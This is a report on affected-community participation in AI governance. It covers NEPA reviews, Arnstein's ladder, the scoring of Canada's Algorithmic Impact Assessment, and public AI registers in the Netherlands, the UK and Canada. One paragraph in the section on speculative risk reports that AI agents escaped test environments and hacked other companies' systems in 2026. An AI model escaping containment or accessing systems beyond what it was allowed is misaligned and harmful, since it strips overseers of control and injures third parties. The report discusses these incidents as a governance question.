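# Affected-community participation and impact assessment in frontier AI risk governance

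## What do impact assessment, public participation and frontier risk governance mean?

An impact assessment is a document that an organisation writes before taking a decision, setting out how the decision would probably affect people or the environment. Public participation is any arrangement through which people outside the deciding body inform, influence or share a decision. Governments have combined the two for more than fifty years, at first for projects such as railways and dams, and more recently for software that helps officials decide who gets a benefit or whom to investigate. Frontier risk governance is newer, and covers the tests, company policies and laws that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Specialists do nearly all of this work.

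### Assessment before a decision

The best-known predecessor of today's impact assessments is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before committing to them. *National Environmental Policy Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes three levels of review. Agencies exempt categories of action that normally do little harm, and these make up the vast majority of cases. For other actions, an agency writes an environmental assessment of up to 75 pages if it expects no significant effects or is unsure, and a full environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects. The impact statement must cover the reasonably foreseeable effects, any irreversible use of resources, and a reasonable range of alternatives to the proposal.

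Traditionally the public has had its main chance to comment between the draft statement and the final one. The review of a proposed railway in Utah followed that order, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). In October 2020 the Surface Transportation Board, the agency that must approve new railway lines, published a draft statement on an 88-mile line that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. It held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. In August 2021 it published the final statement, which was more than 3,600 pages long. That December the Board approved the line, concluding that its benefits outweighed the environmental harm.

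The Act allowed the Board to reach that conclusion. An agency must consider the effects of its actions but need not avoid them, and it need not change an impact statement because of a public comment. In the Supreme Court's words, NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Objectors can sue, and in this case a Colorado county and several environmental groups did. An appeals court threw out the approval, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025 and told judges to defer to agencies, including on which effects to study.

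The public's role in NEPA reviews has since shrunk. The Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, had maintained government-wide NEPA regulations since 1978. It withdrew them in 2025 and invited comments on the withdrawal. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports about 108,385 submissions, of which some 90,000 were campaign form letters and about 457 were unique. The council left the withdrawal unchanged because no comment altered its view that it lacked the legal authority to bind other agencies. Departments now set their own procedures. *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that Interior officials must publish a notice that they will prepare an environmental impact statement, but can choose whether to circulate a draft or seek further comment. *Agencies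 Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, lists similar changes at several other departments.

Before that retreat, NEPA had already served as a template for AI. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a US research group, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, in which Reisman, Schultz and colleagues proposed adapting the environmental statement for public agencies that use automated decision systems. They conceded that NEPA had by no means solved environmental degradation, but credited it with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science.

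Under their scheme, before an agency acquires an automated decision system, it publishes its definition of the term, which should cover a tool that scores teachers but not a spell-checker. It discloses each system and its purpose. It then assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, talks to those communities, and says how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public comments on all of this. If the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly and will not correct the problem, people can go to an oversight body or a court. The agency repeats the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

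The right of challenge goes well beyond NEPA, since Reisman and colleagues wanted the public to be able to stop a system that failed the people it was meant to serve. Without a check like this, they thought, agencies could treat the assessment as a formality and then forget it. To show the harm secrecy can do, they cited New Orleans, where the police had used a predictive system from the data company Palantir without public knowledge. After journalists exposed it, the mayor's office let the contract lapse.

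The general idea of impact assessment spread faster than its more demanding version. In 2021, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* reported interest from government offices to company boardrooms, and Canada already required its federal agencies to complete a checklist-style assessment.

### How much say: Arnstein's ladder

"We consulted the public" can describe very different things. The usual tool for telling them apart is the scale in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which ranks eight arrangements by how much power they give to people who normally have none. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US government's Model Cities programme, based the scale on urban renewal and anti-poverty schemes.

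| Rung | What participants get | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full managerial power | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the seats where decisions are made | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | The ability to negotiate and trade with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | A seat from which to advise, while officials decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give their views | Tokenism |
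| 3. Informing | Information, usually one way | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment of their supposed failings | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | A place on a rubber-stamp committee | Non-participation |

Consultation matters most for what follows, because NEPA comments and most exercises on AI belong on that rung. Arnstein objected that it lets people speak but obliges nobody to take notice. At a public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a grant proposal that residents had had no part in drafting, then asked for a show of hands on whether anyone favoured a health clinic. She also reported that consultation worked in Denver. Local shops there overcharged poor residents, and planners had assumed that the residents needed lessons in how to shop. Residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides dropped the lessons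 and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This worked because residents supplied a fact the planners lacked and the planners were willing to act on it, but consultation guarantees only that residents can say what they know.

Arnstein's remarks on surveys also apply to AI. Opinions that people give without knowing their options are weak evidence of what they want. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they wanted small playgrounds, but most didn't know what else was on offer. Arnstein suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was an option.

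Arnstein herself acknowledged several of the ladder's limits. Officials and residents are not uniform groups, a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs, and hers leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, such as racism among officials and distrust and weak organisation among residents. The ladder also measures only power, so a high rung does not show that the decision was good or that the right people held power. AI Now's right of challenge does not fit neatly on any rung, because it would let outsiders block a decision without sharing in it.

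Even so, the scale describes current practice on AI quite well. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation. The essay distinguishes giving input to someone else's decision from holding binding authority over how a system runs, and criticizes policy documents for often conflating the two.

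### Who takes part

The word "public" can cover several different groups. An affected community is an identifiable group of people whose interests a system or decision affects, whether or not they use the system. In the Utah case, that would include people living beside the line. The general public is everyone, most of whom had never heard of the railway. Organised stakeholders are organisations with an ongoing interest and the means to pursue it, such as the environmental groups that sued and the counties that wanted the line. Experts are people with specialist knowledge of the effects, such as those who analyse wetlands or air pollution for an impact statement.

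One person can belong to several of these groups. The Denver residents, for example, were also experts on their own shops. But treating one group's views as another's causes problems. The 90,000 form letters to the Council on Environmental Quality showed how well campaigns can mobilise supporters, but they are little evidence of what most Americans think or what people near a given project need.

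*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), objects to the word "stakeholders" and prefers "rights-holders", meaning those whose lives and interests AI materially affects, often without their knowledge or consent. This is close to what political theorists call the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle is demanding but usable for a decision about a railway. But if a technology might harm people anywhere, the affected community could be all of humanity, including people not yet born, and it is much less clear what a say would consist of.

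### Frontier models and expert tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its generality makes its impacts hard to assess, because the same model may write software, tutor a child and search a network for weaknesses, and its developer does not know in advance who will use it for what.

In the EU's AI Act, systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce that risk, and a Code of Practice explains in more detail how they can do so.

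A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. It usually centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches them. One threshold might be the ability to give a person with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. Every threshold reflects a risk tolerance, the most risk the decision-maker will accept, though companies do not always state this tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm.

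Developers rely on experts to evaluate whether a model has crossed a threshold. These experts give the model test tasks, try to misuse it, and estimate how its abilities could lead to harm. Their results can show what the model is able to do under test, but technical skill does not settle how much danger other people should have to live with.

### Two origins

Concern about algorithms in government grew out of harm to people investigators could identify. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the standard example. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which benefit claims to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small paperwork errors, and demanded that they repay whole years of benefits. Many families fell deep into debt. The national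 ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than two hundred families in 2017, but the wider practice took years to become public. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal.

The model was only part of the cause. Harsh repayment rules and officials who would not listen did much of the damage, and an assessment confined to the software would have missed them. The parents knew early on that something was badly wrong. The practical case for asking affected communities is that they have evidence the deciding body lacks.

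Frontier governance began with forecasts by researchers and philosophers, who had argued for decades that machines more capable than people might escape human control. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The first frontier safety frameworks appeared later that year. Because the predicted harms had not happened yet, developers built tests instead of drawing on victims' experience, and the people who could design and interpret those tests gained most of the influence.

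IHRB argues that local fights over AI data centres and unease about frontier models come from the same failure of governance, because in both cases a few companies make the decisions rather than the people exposed to the consequences. That seems right as an account of who holds power, but the same remedy may not suit both. A town can negotiate with a company over water use because residents know what they stand to lose.

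### What makes a risk speculative

Critics of frontier governance often call the risks it addresses speculative. In this report, a speculative risk is one that has disputed causes and no record of past cases from which to estimate it. A large asteroid strike is very unlikely in any given year but is not speculative in this sense, since craters supply a record and the physics is settled. The Surface Transportation Board used the word differently when it called the effects of future oil drilling in Utah "speculative". It meant that nobody had yet planned these particular wells and that other agencies would have to approve them, not that the effects of oil wells were unknown.

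Environmental regulators faced the same difficulty decades ago. US agencies that lacked important information about a project's effects once had to describe the worst case. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) replaced that requirement with one to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects using methods that scientists generally accept. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that credible evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on "pure conjecture". The rule ended in 2025 along with the council's other regulations, but its distinction between supported analysis and conjecture is still sensible. Frontier AI risks are hard to classify this way because there is plenty of evidence about what models can do, but much less agreement on how to estimate the probability of a disaster from it.

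For years, AI systems that break out of a test and attack other computers existed mainly in thought experiments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, counted four firms among the targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the affair as the first test of the EU's powers. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

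These break-ins mean that one step in the predicted chain of events is no longer speculative, and they had identifiable victims. They were not the catastrophe that the forecasts describe, and they do not show how likely it is. Other steps, such as a lasting loss of human control, have no precedent, so it makes little sense to call frontier risk as a whole either speculative or established.

Public-sector methods involve asking people about a system that can be described and a harm they can recognise. Can these methods also inform decisions about harms that would be global and have not yet happened? If so, which decisions can they inform, and who should be asked?

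## How does Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment work, and how much does consultation count?

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a scored form that federal departments must complete and publish before they put an automated decision system into use. The requirement comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied since April 2019 and was issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government management. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

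The rules cover any tool that makes an administrative decision about someone or helps an official make one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, who may enter Canada, and whether to open an investigation into a person's conduct. The rules also cover simple if-then systems that don't use AI, but not systems still in a test environment.

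### Filling in the questionnaire

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for the AIA, and the department's own staff answer the questions. They answer them first at the start of the design phase, when many of the answers describe plans, and again just before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the second version. After that, they must review the AIA on a schedule they choose, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

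The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the Board's administrative arm, maintains the assessment form. In October 2025 its guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, listed 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that earn points for managing the risk.

| Area | What the department describes | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, public scrutiny, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
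| System | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Secrecy, explainability, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, bias | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | | **65** | **169** |
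| Consultation | Whom the department consulted, and what it did with the answers | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 65 |
| **All mitigation areas** | | **41** | **75** |

Most of the scored questions are multiple choice. For example, a department rates the likely effect on people's rights from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", then explains its choice in a text box that carries no points. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat decides how many points each question is worth by judging its significance relative to the others.

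Questions about data carry more points in total than questions about impact, so where a system gets its information can count for more than what it does to people. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other points would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is only the second-lowest of the four levels. Any real system with severe effects would score points elsewhere too, but it would need those points to reach the top two levels.

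The Secretariat also tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department does not know the answer.

### From score to impact level

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department takes 15% off the raw score. If it is lower, nothing comes off. The result is the "current score", and its percentage of the maximum gives the level:

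- Level I, 0 to 25%: little to no impact, usually brief and reversible
- Level II, 26 to 50%: moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term
- Level III, 51 to 75%: high impact, hard to reverse and ongoing
- Level IV, 76 to 100%: very high impact, irreversible and perpetual

If a department's answers give a raw score of 90, or 53% of 169, the system would be at Level III. If the department also has 60 of the 75 mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. That leaves 76.5, or 45% of 169, which would put the system at Level II.

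The level appears to follow from the reduced score, since the deduction would otherwise have no purpose, though the Secretariat does not state this outright. The Secretariat says that carrying out the safeguards a level requires will not lower that level. A department can change the level only by completing a new AIA with updated information.

The deduction can lower a system by one level at most. By the same arithmetic, it does so only when the raw score is roughly 26 to 29%, 51 to 58%, or 76 to 88%. A system with the maximum raw score would still be at 85% after the deduction, well inside Level IV.

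### What each level requires

The table below follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board has since amended.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | None needed | None needed | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
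| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of the system | Notice, plus published details of the system |
| Explanation | General, for common results | Individual, after a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

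From Level II upwards, departments must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for studying how a policy affects people of different genders and backgrounds. At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor results afterwards, consult their own lawyers, and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

The line between Levels II and III matters most. Under the raw score in the worked example, a human would have had to make every final decision, and the head of the department would have had to approve the system. The deduction removes both requirements. The safeguards behind the deduction may be good enough to justify that, but a department could earn the points with audit trails and privacy measures, which are no substitute for an official who looks at the case before refusing someone.

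Even a system that scores 100% is not prohibited, but the Treasury Board has to approve it. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against people based only on an AI-predicted probability of crime.

Peer review is the main outside check on the department's answers. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should first check the AIA against the evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers normally need five years' relevant experience and must be able to get security clearance. The department chooses them and may publish a plain-language summary instead of their full review. This seems a reasonable check on self-scoring, but Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores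 its system at Level I also avoids the review that might have caught the error.

### What consultation is worth

Consultation accounts for four questions and 10 of the 75 mitigation points. A department needs 60 points to get the full deduction of 15% from its score, and it can earn 65 from the other measures. It can therefore get the full deduction without consulting anyone, even if it loses five points elsewhere.

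A department with between 50 and 59 points from other measures could use the points for consultation to reach the threshold. Even then, the system's level would change only if its raw score fell within one of the narrow ranges above. For most systems, then, consulting people has no effect on the level.

Another problem is that departments could earn the consultation points without consulting the people affected. Version 0.10.0 of the form, which departments could use until the end of 2025, gave one point for consulting colleagues inside the federal government and one for consulting anyone outside it. Consulting the communications office therefore earned as much as consulting the people whose benefits were at stake. The score did not depend on how many groups the department consulted or what they said.

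The newer form covers consultation with affected people better. In the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments still tick the internal and external groups they have consulted. They must also state whether they consulted the clients the system will affect most, and whether they consulted clients or communities it will harm. A department that answers no has to explain why. It also records any serious concerns people raised and how it handled them.

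Neither the guide nor the questionnaire shows how the 10 points are divided. If consulting colleagues and consulting outsiders still earn one point each, the questions about affected people could account for most of the rest, and internal and external consultation would no longer count equally. The threshold would be just as easy to reach without the points for affected people.

Departments publish their answers, so a department that refuses to consult now leaves a written reason that a journalist or an opposition politician can quote. This may turn out to be a stronger incentive than the points, but it is not a duty. The 2023 directive required departments to consult lawyers and, from Level II, experts, but not the people affected by the decisions. It also provided no public comment period on an AIA before launch. The peer review guide recommends including people from affected groups "where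 possible".

The highest level of participation the form rewards is consultation, the fourth of eight rungs on Arnstein's ladder. Talking only to colleagues would not count as any rung.

### Two completed assessments

Published AIAs show how departments use the form in practice. Both of the examples here date from version 0.10.0.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a machine-learning model for employment insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, officials may have to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 of these tasks arise each year. The model predicts whether an older claim's benefit would go up, go down or stay the same, so that the department can close the cases where nothing would change. The department reported that the model identified no-change claims correctly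 90% of the time. In the worst case it described, the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is entitled to more money.

The department gave the system a raw score of 30, which put it at Level I, the lowest level. At that level, the system needed no peer review and no notice to claimants. The department had consulted its legal, privacy, communications, data and policy staff, but nobody outside the government. It had little reason to consult more widely, because extra points for consultation could not have lowered the system's level any further.

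Claimants might have had views on the safeguards. Officials check a random sample of closed cases, and they recalculate a claim if the person enquires about it. The second safeguard works only for people who suspect they are owed money, and claimants know better than the department does whether they would suspect it.

The written answers are also thin. The department pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers. It used the paragraph to explain why the system would have little effect on people's rights, and again to explain its answer on equality, dignity and privacy. The scoring did not penalise this because the text boxes carry no points.

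Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* is more careful. It covers an AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of public servants' pay problems, many of them caused by the government's Phoenix pay system. The assistant gathers the relevant records and rules and recommends what to do, and a compensation agent decides. The department had been consulting these agents since October 2023. They said that looking up information by hand was one of the main things slowing them down, and the department designed the assistant to do that work. This is a good example of consultation improving a system, though the people consulted were its users.

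The people with pay problems were represented by their unions, the only outside group listed on the form. This was reasonable, since unions represent public servants in pay disputes. Listing the unions earned one point, the same as listing the department's internal offices. The department's mitigation score of 38 was high enough for the full deduction, which lowered its raw score from 54 to 46, at Level II. It received this deduction even though it answered "no" when asked whether people would have a process for challenging the decision.

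Questions about data accounted for most of the risk points in both cases, with 18 of 30 for employment insurance and 31 of 54 for the pay assistant. Connecting to another IT system added four points to each score. The employment insurance model's effects on rights, equality, health and income also added four points in total.

Two examples cannot establish what is typical. Departments post their AIAs individually on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, where other entries include a border programme that uses a smartphone app and facial recognition. There seems to be no published count of how many AIAs record consultation outside government, even after seven years. The separate federal AI register does not fill this gap, because most of the 409 systems that *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed are for internal use.

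### What visa applicants saw that the assessment missed

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an AIA against the experience of affected people. It examines the system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort temporary resident visa applications by risk, which affects how officials handle them. The study compares the department's AIA and the peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body, with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

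They found three mismatches between the official account and applicants' experience. The official documents presented the system as transparent, but applicants could not tell how officials had judged them and tried to work it out by comparing their cases with other people's. The documents also described one uniform procedure, but applicants' experience depended heavily on their nationality and where they were applying from. Finally, applicants described waiting as a harm in itself because it left them and their families unable to plan, and the AIA did not adequately capture this harm.

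The point about waiting is the most useful for the design of the form. Even in the 2025 version, departments estimate how long the effects of a decision will last, but no impact question covers how long a person waits for the decision. Clear service standards appear only as one of several fairness measures a department can tick. Applicants would probably have raised the issue in a few conversations.

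Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, and people with bad experiences have more reason to post. Their posts also cannot show whether the sorting system caused any particular delay. The study is therefore better evidence of which harms the assessment left out than of how common or serious they are. It also raises the problem that, even with a better form, most of the people the system affects would have little political means of making the department listen, because they live outside Canada and cannot vote there.

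### Revisions since 2019

The form has grown steadily. The first version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions. A later edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 85, with 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation, and the 2025 edition has 106. The Secretariat has to review the directive every two years and has completed four reviews.

The first round, in 2020–21, clarified the requirements and strengthened those on transparency and quality. The second produced guidance for departments. The third, in 2022–23, made larger changes. Departments now had to give their reasons for automating, consider the effects on people with disabilities, and publish the AIA before launch. The earlier directive had required them to complete the AIA before launch but did not require them to publish it by then.

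In the third round, the Secretariat proposed adding Indigenous groups, accessibility working groups and others to the form's lists of possible consultees. Respondents supported the additions, according to the Secretariat's summary of the feedback, *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Many also wanted open and inclusive ways to take part in designing and reviewing automated systems. In response, the Secretariat's commitments included longer lists and guidance encouraging departments to consult external groups. The employment insurance case suggests that departments can easily ignore such encouragement.

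The fourth round began in 2024 and dealt with human rights, disability, banned uses, the wording of the form and compliance. The Secretariat said it wanted to "increase and verify" compliance, which strongly suggests it could not be sure departments were following the rules. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each AIA, along with a summary of how the system was fair, effective and transparent and met the directive's requirements. The same official would send the summary to the Secretariat before launch, and the Secretariat would publish an overview of these summaries every year.

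At least some of the proposal has taken effect. The October 2025 guide mentions the approval of AIAs and a reporting clause with the same number as the one proposed. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting a US standard on AI risk to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

Another proposal would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. This may help affected people more than the consultation points, because complaints describe what the system has already done to someone and the department would have to act on what it learned. However, the Secretariat also proposed dropping the duty to release custom source code, arguing that no other federal software is subject to it.

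The government still enforces the directive itself. Under the 2023 version, a department that broke the rules faced whatever measures the Treasury Board considered appropriate under federal financial law. People could challenge decisions about their own cases through any existing appeal process, but the directive gave nobody outside government a procedure for contesting the AIA itself, which Reisman and colleagues had considered essential in 2018.

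## What have AI registers and duties to consult achieved in the public sector?

An AI register is a public list of the AI or algorithmic systems that an authority uses, with a description of each. Canada's questionnaire produces a separate document about each system, whereas a register lets a resident, councillor or journalist see the authority's systems in one place. A duty to consult goes further by requiring the authority to ask people what they think.

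Registers have made many more systems visible. The Dutch national register had 1,000 entries by September 2025, although nobody could say how many were missing. Duties to consult have achieved much less, partly because they are weak and new. In the best-documented case, Amsterdam officials took advice on how to build a system from a council representing benefit recipients, but rejected the council's advice not to build it.

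### What a register entry contains

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched their AI registers in September 2020. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, counted eight entries across the two cities. Helsinki's five mostly described chatbots that answered questions about city services. Amsterdam's three covered automated parking checks, a program that routed complaints about public spaces to the right department, and a model that estimated whether someone was illegally renting out a home to tourists.

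The Dutch government followed in 2022 with a national Algorithm Register, which ministries, agencies and municipalities all use. One entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in machine-translated English, describes Smart Check, a program that Amsterdam tested for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The entry states the system's purpose and status, gives an email address, and lists the types of data the system used, such as housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits. It also explains what staff did with the result, gives the city's reasons for using the system, and names the risk assessments the city carried out, with a link to one of them.

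The entry shows that the system existed, whom to contact and which documents to request. Applicants cannot find out from it whether the system flagged them or how to object.

The UK and Canada also have registers. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a template with a short plain-language description and a longer technical section. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Canada launched its federal register, which is closer to an inventory, in November 2025.

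| Register | Who files entries | Is filing compulsory? | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Helsinki | The two cities | No | 8 in 2021 |
| Dutch national register | Public bodies at every level | Not by law, though ministries have agreed targets | 1,000 in September 2025 |
| UK recording standard | Mainly central government departments | Yes, as government policy since 2024 | 33 in January 2025 |
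| Canadian federal register | Federal departments and agencies | Federal policy | 409 in the first edition |

These totals are a poor guide to which government is the most open, because the registers cover different things. Canada lists office tools that a British department would not have to report.

### How complete the Dutch register is

In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* reported that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems and had published only 5% of them in the register. That figure understates the register's coverage, because the 433 included 167 experiments as well as systems the organisations had already abandoned. DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a legal news item about the audit, notes that organisations do not have to register every AI system.

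The Court of Audit concluded that organisations have an incentive to rate their own systems as low risk, because a low rating spares them further requirements. Canadian departments have the same incentive when they score their own AIAs. The audit also found that organisations did not know whether 35% of the systems they were using met expectations, so they could not use a register to tell the public how well those systems worked.

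The register then grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 in September, according to a letter from the state secretary responsible for it to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Ministries had promised to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. They set their own timetables for "impactful" algorithms, a broader category that includes many systems for choosing whom to check.

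Progress in publishing algorithms varied widely even within one ministry. In 2025 the finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer that customs had published all 48 of its impactful algorithms. The tax authority, whose risk-scoring model had contributed to the childcare benefits scandal, had published 35 of the 84 it had identified. The education ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it expected to finish by July 2026, and another ministry gave the end of 2026 as its date in a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer.

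Progress in 2026 is harder to judge. In June, the Dutch interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a response to research on automated risk selection, still listed filling the register as a continuing task and gave no total number of entries. On the ministries' own timetables, the register was not due to be complete before the end of the year. Without a reliable count of the systems in use, even a much larger number of entries would not show how close the register was to completion.

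The Dutch government has so far decided against a legal duty to register. In August 2025 it told the senate that it was considering one (Eerste Kamer, 2025), but by September the state secretary had concluded that the time was not right and preferred standards that auditors could check. The state secretary also asked the government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries. This is probably more useful than another deadline for registering important systems, because an organisation that wrongly classifies a system as unimportant can leave it out and still meet the deadline.

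### Informing people without giving them a say

Cath and Jansen objected mainly to what the first registers left out. The two cities filed entries voluntarily, and none covered welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms had caused some of the worst harm. Amsterdam listed its own crowd-monitoring experiment but not the police's facial recognition trials in the same locations. In 2021 the city removed two entries without clearly explaining why. Cath and Jansen called the enthusiasm for such registers "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that make people feel safe without protecting them.

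They also objected, more fundamentally, that registers start from the assumption that the city should use AI, and describe a system after officials have made that choice. Residents get information, the third rung of Arnstein's ladder, but no opportunity to say that they do not want the system.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made the case for registers in a 2020 editorial, which prompted Cath and Jansen's criticism. As they quote him, he argued that officials behave better when someone may be watching, and that users who can watch AI services can influence how those services behave. He also thought cities could easily add more systems later. Cath and Jansen replied that watching takes time and expertise, and usually falls to a few overworked campaigners and journalists. They pointed out that Dutch activists had already defeated a national welfare-fraud detection system in court without a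 register.

Floridi was right that registers could expand. The Dutch register now includes customs and tax algorithms and a welfare-fraud model, although Cath and Jansen had thought the most sensitive systems unlikely to appear. However, the government said in a November 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025) that organisations could withhold all or part of an entry that fraudsters might use to avoid detection, provided they could justify doing so. This exception is reasonable, but it applies to the systems that people under suspicion have most reason to ask about.

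The evidence on oversight favours Cath and Jansen. Local authorities use most of the AI systems in the Dutch public sector, according to the data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024*. In surveys the report cites, municipal organisations had a limited overview of their own systems, councillors doubted that they knew enough about AI, and only a few local audit bodies had looked into the subject.

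People also need to know that a system has affected them before they have any reason to look it up. The November letter said that when risk selection prompts a fraud check that leads to a decision, the decision should say so, preferably with a link to general information such as the register entry. In June 2026, the interior ministry reported that a small study of public service bodies had found that they were not yet doing this, though some were working on it. The ministry warned against generalising from so limited a study. Adding this statement to decision letters might make the register more useful to citizens than adding several hundred more entries.

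### What the law says about asking people

The EU's AI Act goes beyond registration for "high-risk" uses, a category that includes some systems for deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers must assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe:

- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
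- which groups it is likely to affect
- the specific harms those groups could suffer
- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. Public authorities must also register their high-risk uses in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. But entries on policing and migration go into a section the public cannot see.

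Article 27 requires the organisation to identify affected groups but not to talk to them. Involving them is mentioned only in a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which says organisations "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating text would have obliged most organisations to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, but the final Act dropped that duty. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* describes stakeholder involvement as something the Act requires, which is an overstatement, at least for these assessments.

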